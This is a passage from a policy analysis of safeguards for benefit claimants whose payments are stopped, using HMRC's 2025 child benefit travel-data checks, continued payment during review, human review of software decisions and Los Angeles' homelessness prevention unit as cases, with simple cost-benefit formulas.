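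HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. It may have no contact with a parent between the first claim for a baby and the child's sixteenth birthday, so a family that moves abroad without telling HMRC can keep being paid for years. In 2024 HMRC began checking claimants against Home Office records of air passengers. Airlines send most of these details before departure, so the records include people who cancelled or missed the flight.

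In a pilot, the Home Office looked for child benefit claimants who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), experienced staff first checked tax records and removed 527 people who showed signs of having a current job in Britain. HMRC then stopped payments to the other 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It judged 61 per cent of them ineligible, a higher share than in its other child benefit checks. The remaining 1,411 families were eligible but went without the money while they gathered proof.

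HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025 and dropped the first check of tax records. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and it thought the check was too complicated for their temporary replacements. At a workshop, people working on the project agreed to drop the check, and no senior official was responsible for the project as a whole. The Home Office search had also grown from one year of travel to five, which HMRC noticed only later. Some parents came under suspicion for time abroad before their child was born.

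By the end of October HMRC had stopped payments to 23,794 families. About 14,400 of them were eligible and 9,300 were not, according to a letter to MPs from HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026). In Northern Ireland 744 of 826 families were eligible. Many people there fly out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, crossing a land border that the flight data do not cover.

HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 with a different process.

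| | August to October 2025 | From March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax records | Staff check them only after the payment stops | Staff check them before writing to anyone |
| Payment | Stops when the enquiry opens | Continues for at least a month |
| First form for people who travelled to Europe | 14 pages, 73 questions | 6 pages, 15 questions |
| Usual proof of residence | Tickets, bank statements, a school letter and a GP's summary | Tickets and bank statements |
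| No reply after a month | HMRC ends the claim | HMRC suspends the payment and allows another month |

A family that replies in time no longer goes without payments while it waits for a decision. Under the old process, about 1,600 of the eligible families were still waiting for one at the end of December, at least two months after their money stopped.

HMRC needed to ask families themselves before stopping their payments, because restoring the check of tax records would not have protected everyone who was eligible. When HMRC ran a simplified version of that check in the autumn, it cleared 5,327 families. Had it done this at the start, roughly 9,000 eligible families would still have lost their payments, some perhaps because the self-employed do not appear in those records.

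If HMRC asks families before stopping their payments, it pays an extra month's benefit to those who are not entitled to it. At 2026–27 rates, that is £117 for a family with one child and £195 for a family with two. If all 9,300 ineligible families have one or two children, the total is between £1.1 million and £1.8 million, compared with the £60 million that HMRC says the exercise protected. HMRC can also try to recover the extra payments.

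HMRC stopped payments first because a suspension had the effect of "prompting customers to contact us", according to an internal document quoted in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. The new process still uses suspensions this way, but only for people who have not replied to a letter, so someone whose letter went to an old address can still lose her payment without knowing why. Asking first also does little for a tenant if the agency withholds her money while it waits for a reply, as the DWP can when it gives tenants 14 days to object to a managed payment.

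The early results are encouraging. HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries by 27 July 2026 and closed about 650. Marks reports that almost half of the people in the closed enquiries were ineligible, compared with 39 per cent in the first rollout. That share could change a good deal as HMRC closes the other 3,400 or so.

Nobody knows exactly how many of the 23,794 stops were wrong. In the autumn HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, which the National Audit Office thinks probably lowered the standard of proof. If the pilot's share of genuine claimants had held, about 11,000 families would have been eligible, not 14,400. But HMRC also ends the claims of people who never reply, some of whom may be eligible.

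### Paying until the review

Many American programmes offer to continue payments during a review for people who ask by the deadline. This lets a tenant pay her rent while she waits, though it does not speed up the review. If the agency's decision was right, the agency loses the money it paid in the meantime.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the agency is wrong. Suppose a share p of its proposed stops are mistakes. Each wrong stop does harm worth H, and each needless continued payment loses L. Paying on is worthwhile when

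pH > (1 − p)L

H must be more than twice L if a third of the stops are wrong, and more than nine times L if a tenth are.

For child benefit, if L is £117, one month's payment for one child, and p is 61 per cent, the share HMRC found eligible, checking before stopping payment is worthwhile when a wrong stop would do more than £76 of harm. With the pilot's lower share of mistakes, the threshold is about £186. A parent who borrows at high interest to cover a month's shopping could lose that much.

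Rent involves larger sums. Nathan Roberts, the tenant who took the DWP to court over payments to his landlord, received £459.64 a month for housing in early 2024. The table gives L for two waits from earlier cases, assuming that the agency keeps paying that amount and recovers none of it from people who lose. L is £756 for the 50 days or so that the DWP took to reconsider a managed payment, and £3,914 for the 37 weeks of an average benefit appeal.

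| Share of stops that are wrong | Harm needed to justify paying for 50 days | Harm needed to justify paying for 37 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £6,800 | £35,200 |
| 33% | £1,500 | £7,800 |
| 50% | £760 | £3,900 |
| 61% | £480 | £2,500 |

For Maria Keane, whose invented rent is £1,000 a month, every figure would be a little more than twice as high.

Estimating the harm takes more guesswork. As an illustration, if a family evicted because of a wrong stop spends six months in temporary accommodation at £1,500 a month, the council pays £9,000. Most wrong stops do not end in eviction, so H is £9,000 multiplied by the chance that one does. If a third of stops are wrong, that chance has to exceed 17 per cent for the 50-day wait and 87 per cent for the 37-week wait.

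Neither figure is easy to reach. In 50 days a private tenant in England would miss at most two monthly payments, which is below the threshold for mandatory eviction unless she was already behind. Over 37 weeks eviction becomes much more likely, and in Maria's case the bailiffs come before the tribunal's ruling, but 87 per cent is still high. The figure would fall to 43 per cent if the agency recovered half of what it overpaid, or if half the stops were wrong and it recovered nothing.

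So if we count only the council's costs, continued payment is hard to justify when an agency is careful and fairly easy to justify when it is careless. But those costs leave out most of the harm. Collinson and colleagues found that evictions in American cities led to more hospital visits and lower earnings. A housing budget doesn't include these harms, or the harm to a child who has to change schools. The calculation also counts money paid to an ineligible household as a complete loss, although that household may be poor and use it for rent.

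Continuing payment during a review can change p. If asking for a review means another eight months of benefit, people who know the agency was right have a reason to ask. A duty to repay discourages them, but it also discourages honest claimants. Faster reviews weaken the incentive without deterring honest claimants, and they also make L smaller.

### Software that may approve but not refuse

Another approach lets software approve clear cases but requires it to pass every doubtful one to a person. Nowak (2026) applies this rule to humanitarian aid in *AllotNet*, which describes a small model that ranks households in need and plans how far a budget will stretch. The system may build a queue for human review, but "may not reject anyone on its own". A person can veto its choices, change the weights and see why a household ranks where it does.

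Nowak has trained the model only on an invented population whose preferences were fixed in advance. Its planner came within 1 per cent of the best possible result, which is a good test of the code but does not show how real families would fare.

An agency can easily comply with a ban on refusals by software without protecting anybody. HMRC told the auditors that it used no automated decisions in its child benefit checks and that staff suspended the payments themselves. More than half of the families whose payments they suspended were eligible. The ban would not have prevented this, because staff made the decisions, acting on travel records before anyone had spoken to the families.

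A place in a queue can also amount to a refusal. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that used mobile phone data to find poor households. In a rural evaluation, it missed 53 per cent of those it should have reached. Under AllotNet's rule, those households would have stayed on a list, and if the money had run out before their turn, they would have got nothing and had no refusal to challenge. Homeless people in San Francisco with low scores are in much the same position.

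Waiting for a human decision is fairly safe for someone who already receives a benefit, as long as the payment continues. A new applicant has no payment yet and may lose her home because of the wait. Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications a week and its staff can decide 400. If software approves 650, staff can keep up with the other 350. If it approves only 550, the backlog grows by 50 a week and reaches 800 after 16 weeks, which adds two weeks to a new applicant's wait.

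Managers could shorten that queue by letting the software approve more cases, but some approvals would be wrong, and those claimants might later have to repay the money. A deadline after which the agency makes a provisional payment would protect claimants better. The agency could still overpay, but it can limit the amount by covering only the rent.

### Sending tenants at risk to the front

An agency can also review the most urgent cases first. This shortens those people's wait for a human review, which took 57 of the 99 days in Maria's first timetable. It needs no extra reviewers, but other people wait longer. Suppose 500 people are waiting, 100 of them could lose their homes, and staff review 50 cases a week. If staff review cases in order of arrival, the average wait is five weeks. If they review the 100 first, those people wait one week on average and the other 400 wait an average of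 six.

Tenants at risk of eviction are hard to identify. An agency that pays towards someone's rent knows that she is a tenant, but usually not how much rent she owes or whether her landlord has gone to court. The DWP, for example, holds no data on Housing Benefit claimants' rent balances. Landlords have those figures, and the courts have the hearing dates.

Linking official records can take years, and the combined data can still lack an important fact. Los Angeles County started linking health and benefits data in 2006 and now combines records from 11 agencies, including those that deal with homelessness, probation and arrests. Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues (2025) analysed these records in *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* and warned that they do not show whether someone is going through an eviction.

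The cheapest way to find out who is at risk of eviction is to ask the tenant. A notice that a payment will stop could ask her to ring a particular number if she has arrears, a landlord's notice or a court date. Some people would exaggerate to get a quicker review, though staff could ask to see the papers. Asking for papers works badly for excluded occupiers, such as lodgers and many people in temporary accommodation, who have the least time and the least paperwork because their landlords need not give notice in writing.

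The way a review system defines urgency also matters. When Maria asked for a review on 30 March, she had missed one rent payment and had no notice from her landlord. Ranking cases by court date would have put her near the back of the queue, while ranking them by how much of the rent the benefit covered would have put her near the front. If her case had been reviewed within a week and the money paid two weeks later, she would have had it by 20 April, before she missed her third payment, and her landlord could not have used ground 8.

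Information about precarious housing could also be used to select people for investigation. The DWP's housing benefit model already tends to give people in temporary accommodation higher risk scores. An agency that collects data on arrears to protect tenants should keep those data out of the models it uses to decide whom to investigate. Australia's new decision-makers will need much of the same information because they will have to consider the risk of homelessness.

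### An automatic halt

An agency can set its system to pause adverse decisions when something unusual happens, such as a jump in the number of payments stopped or in the share of those decisions that staff reverse. Before the system can restart, someone has to review a sample of cases and explain the jump. The pause does not shorten the wait for human review for people already affected, but it can spare others that wait.

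HMRC had no such rule in 2025, but the National Audit Office published the weekly figures that one might have used.

| Week beginning | New enquiries | Calls from claimants per 100 open enquiries |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | 268 | 8 |
| 15 September | 1,438 | 4 |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 8 |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 13 |
| 6 October | 4,024 | 12 |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 13 |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 13 |
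| 27 October | 743 | 16 |

If HMRC had decided in advance to pause when calls in any week exceeded 10 for every 100 open enquiries, it would have paused after the week of 29 September. HMRC in fact saw the need to act in mid-October and stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month, by which time it had suspended payments to about 14,200 more families. If 61 per cent of them were eligible, like the group as a whole, a pause would have spared roughly 8,600 eligible families.

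A good threshold is easy to choose in hindsight. Calls had already come close to 10 per 100 in mid-August, when fewer than 900 enquiries were open. A slightly stricter rule would have stopped the scheme then and protected even more people, but a manager at the time might have called the stop a false alarm.

The other obvious signals would have worked less well. New enquiries rose fivefold in the week of 15 September, but HMRC had planned the increase, so staff would probably have dismissed an alarm. The early reversal rate was too high, because HMRC generally took longer to confirm that someone was ineligible. By the end of October HMRC had closed about 3,000 cases and found around 2,500 of the families eligible. In January it reported that it had reinstated payments in over 70 per cent of the initial cases, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child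 benefit* (2026). The share later settled at 61 per cent. To avoid this distortion, an agency could pick 200 stops at random each week and finish reviewing all of them quickly.

If staff can resolve a false alarm in a few days, it costs the agency only a few days' extra benefit. It is more serious when a harmful decision raises no alarm, as would probably have happened with Australia's unlawful cancellations.

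### Holding off the landlord

Rent enforcement could pause while a benefit is in dispute. This would not shorten the dispute, but the tenant would still have a home when it ended.

England has taken a small step in this direction. Since 1 May 2026, judges in ground 8 cases against private tenants have had to leave some unpaid rent out of the arrears total. If the tenant is entitled to help with housing costs through Universal Credit, the judge must ignore rent that is unpaid "only because the tenant had not yet received payment of that award" (the Act, quoted by Shelter).

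Suppose a tenant whose rent is £1,000 a month owes £3,200 at the hearing, and £1,500 of that is Universal Credit that the DWP has awarded but not yet paid. The judge counts only £1,700, which is below the threshold of three months' rent, so the landlord cannot use ground 8. The landlord can still ask for an eviction on discretionary grounds, but the judge may then consider why the money is late.

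The National Residential Landlords Association's guide *Tenant not paying rent* tells landlords that arrears caused by a delay in Universal Credit do not count, but Shelter thinks the wording could cover only tenants who have already made a claim and received a decision on it. Shelter also expects lawyers to argue over what judges should do when the facts are unclear.

The word "entitled" makes the rule hard for Maria to use. At her hearing on 27 July, the official record shows no award. Her lawyer could argue that she was entitled to one all along, as the tribunal finds the following February. But the judge would then have to decide a benefits question that the tribunal has not reached, or adjourn until it does. The rule deals fairly well with late payment but may do nothing about a wrong refusal. It mentions only Universal Credit, so it would not help someone like Maya, whose council stopped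 her housing benefit. Most housing association tenants are also still under the old version of ground 8.

Parliament might not have to change the law again. Hopkins (2022), in *Administrative discretion to adjourn possession claims*, proposed stronger protection through the pre-action protocol, which sets out what a landlord should do before going to court, and the practice directions that guide the courts. A protocol could require a landlord to ask whether a benefit dispute caused the arrears and to wait a fixed time for the agency's answer. This requirement would be weaker than a statutory pause, because a judge who must order possession under ground 8 has little room to excuse the tenant.

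A pause costs the landlord money. At £1,000 a month, 37 weeks without rent comes to about £8,500, which a landlord with one flat and a mortgage may not have. Some landlords would avoid tenants on benefits as a result. A tenant could also lodge a hopeless appeal to delay her eviction. Parliament could limit both problems by applying the pause only to the part of the rent that the disputed benefit used to pay, so that the tenant still owes her own share each month. Having the agency pay the landlord during the dispute would be fairer still. The public would then bear the cost, as it does with continued payment, and the landlord would have no reason to go to court.

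### Offering help before the home is lost

Los Angeles County uses a predictive model to decide whom to help. Its Homelessness Prevention Unit, which started in 2021, works from a list of people the model rates as most likely to become homeless. The California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, built the model using the county's linked records. The local news site LAist quoted the lab's director as saying that people on the list have about a one-in-four chance of losing their housing within 18 months.

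Staff phone people on the list, who need not have applied for anything or received an eviction notice. Those who enrol get a caseworker for four to six months and an average of $6,469 towards rent, food, debts or anything else likely to keep them housed. The caseworker may also negotiate with the landlord or sort out a benefit claim. The money often arrives within days. Including staff costs, the county spent about $12,300 per household in 2023–24.

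Three out of four people on the list would probably have kept their homes anyway. It would be indefensible to stop someone's benefit based on a prediction that is wrong this often. Here, a mistake costs the county some money and gives a poor household help it could probably use.

Reaching people is hard. One participant, Jocelyn Escanuela, told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that a call she took in a supermarket queue, offering her $6,000 and a personal assistant, sounded like a scam. In the pilot period, from May 2022 to February 2023, staff enrolled only 335 of the 1,620 people they tried to contact. The rate later rose from 21 to 35 per cent after the unit hired outreach specialists and made other changes. The unit also switched from ringing people every three days, which staff had found hard to keep up, to ringing at least once a week. Staff thought this had the unplanned benefit of making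 the calls seem less like a scam.

Blackwell and colleagues followed the pilot group for 18 months. People who enrolled were 71 per cent less likely to enter a shelter or a street outreach programme than similar people who did not enrol. The absolute numbers are small, with about six of those who enrolled (1.8 per cent) doing so, compared with an adjusted 6.2 per cent of the others. On a broader measure, any official record of homelessness, the figures were 26.6 per cent for those who enrolled and 30.9 per cent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

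If the programme caused the whole difference in shelter and outreach use, the county was spending about $280,000 for each person it kept out of those services. But the programme may look more effective than it is, because someone in the middle of an eviction is both harder to reach by phone and more likely to become homeless. A second analysis offers some evidence that the programme helped. The unit assigned people to caseworkers more or less at random, and those whose caseworker had a high enrolment rate had better outcomes, though this may be because such caseworkers are better at their jobs.

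The lab's director also told LAist that 90 per cent of people complete the programme and are still housed. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the programme lasts six months at most and about 75 per cent would be expected to stay housed for 18 months without any help.

A randomised trial should give a much better answer in 2027. It compares people whom staff contact with others on the same list whom they do not. A trial in Santa Clara County, further north, has already found that financial help can prevent homelessness, according to Nautilus' *Do Homelessness Prevention Programs Work?* (2023). Los Angeles is setting budgets before its own results are in. In February 2026 its supervisors approved a spending plan that cut homelessness prevention programmes along with much else (Schrank, 2026), although a draft of the plan had kept 300 places for the unit (Los Angeles County, 2025).

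A benefits agency could offer similar help without a complicated model. It already knows which tenants will be short of rent next month, because it is about to stop their payments. A caseworker who phoned them could offer a small grant and might also discover that the payment should continue. The call would shorten every part of the interval, which the Los Angeles programme was not meant to do.

### Fraud, staff and reviewers who approve everything

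Each of these designs lets some people keep money they should not have. For most benefits, the extra loss is small compared with what the checks save. HMRC forecast that its travel-data work and some smaller checks would save £389 million over five years at a cost of £28 million, or about £14 for every £1 spent. HMRC now expects to save less. But even if the savings halved and the budget doubled to pay for more careful checks, it would still get back about £3.50 for every £1, above the £3 minimum the government usually expects.

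Warning suspects before stopping their payments is riskier in some cases than in others. A warning letter might give a parent who has moved to Spain another month's child benefit, while a gang claiming in stolen names could take a great deal in that month. An agency could keep the power to stop payments immediately in cases like the gang's, provided that a senior official approves each stop and someone independent reviews it within days.

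Staff shortages are a better objection, and HMRC's experience supports both sides. HMRC dropped the early check because it lacked experienced staff. It then had to train new staff to do a simpler version, set up a team to answer the phones and handle more than 22,500 calls, nearly one for each family, so skipping the check did not save work. But careful checking is slow. When HMRC restarted, it opened only 50 new enquiries a week, compared with 5,240 at the peak, and people who had left the country kept their payments while it increased that number. A slower start still seems right for an agency that does not yet know how often it is wrong.

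A reviewer who approves everything defeats most of these designs. Let c be the share of wrong stops that reviewers catch. Paying until the review then prevents harm only in those cases, so it is worthwhile when

pcH > (1 − p)L

If a third of stops are wrong and reviewers catch half of them, reviewing cases before payment stops is worthwhile only when the harm from a wrong stop (H) is more than four times the loss from continuing a payment that should have stopped (L). If reviewers caught every error, H would only need to be more than twice L. If they catch none, continuing payment during the review only delays the tenant's loss. An agency should estimate the share of wrong stops its reviewers catch (c) by planting cases with known errors before it pays for thousands of reviews. If c is low, the money may be better spent on phoning claimants.
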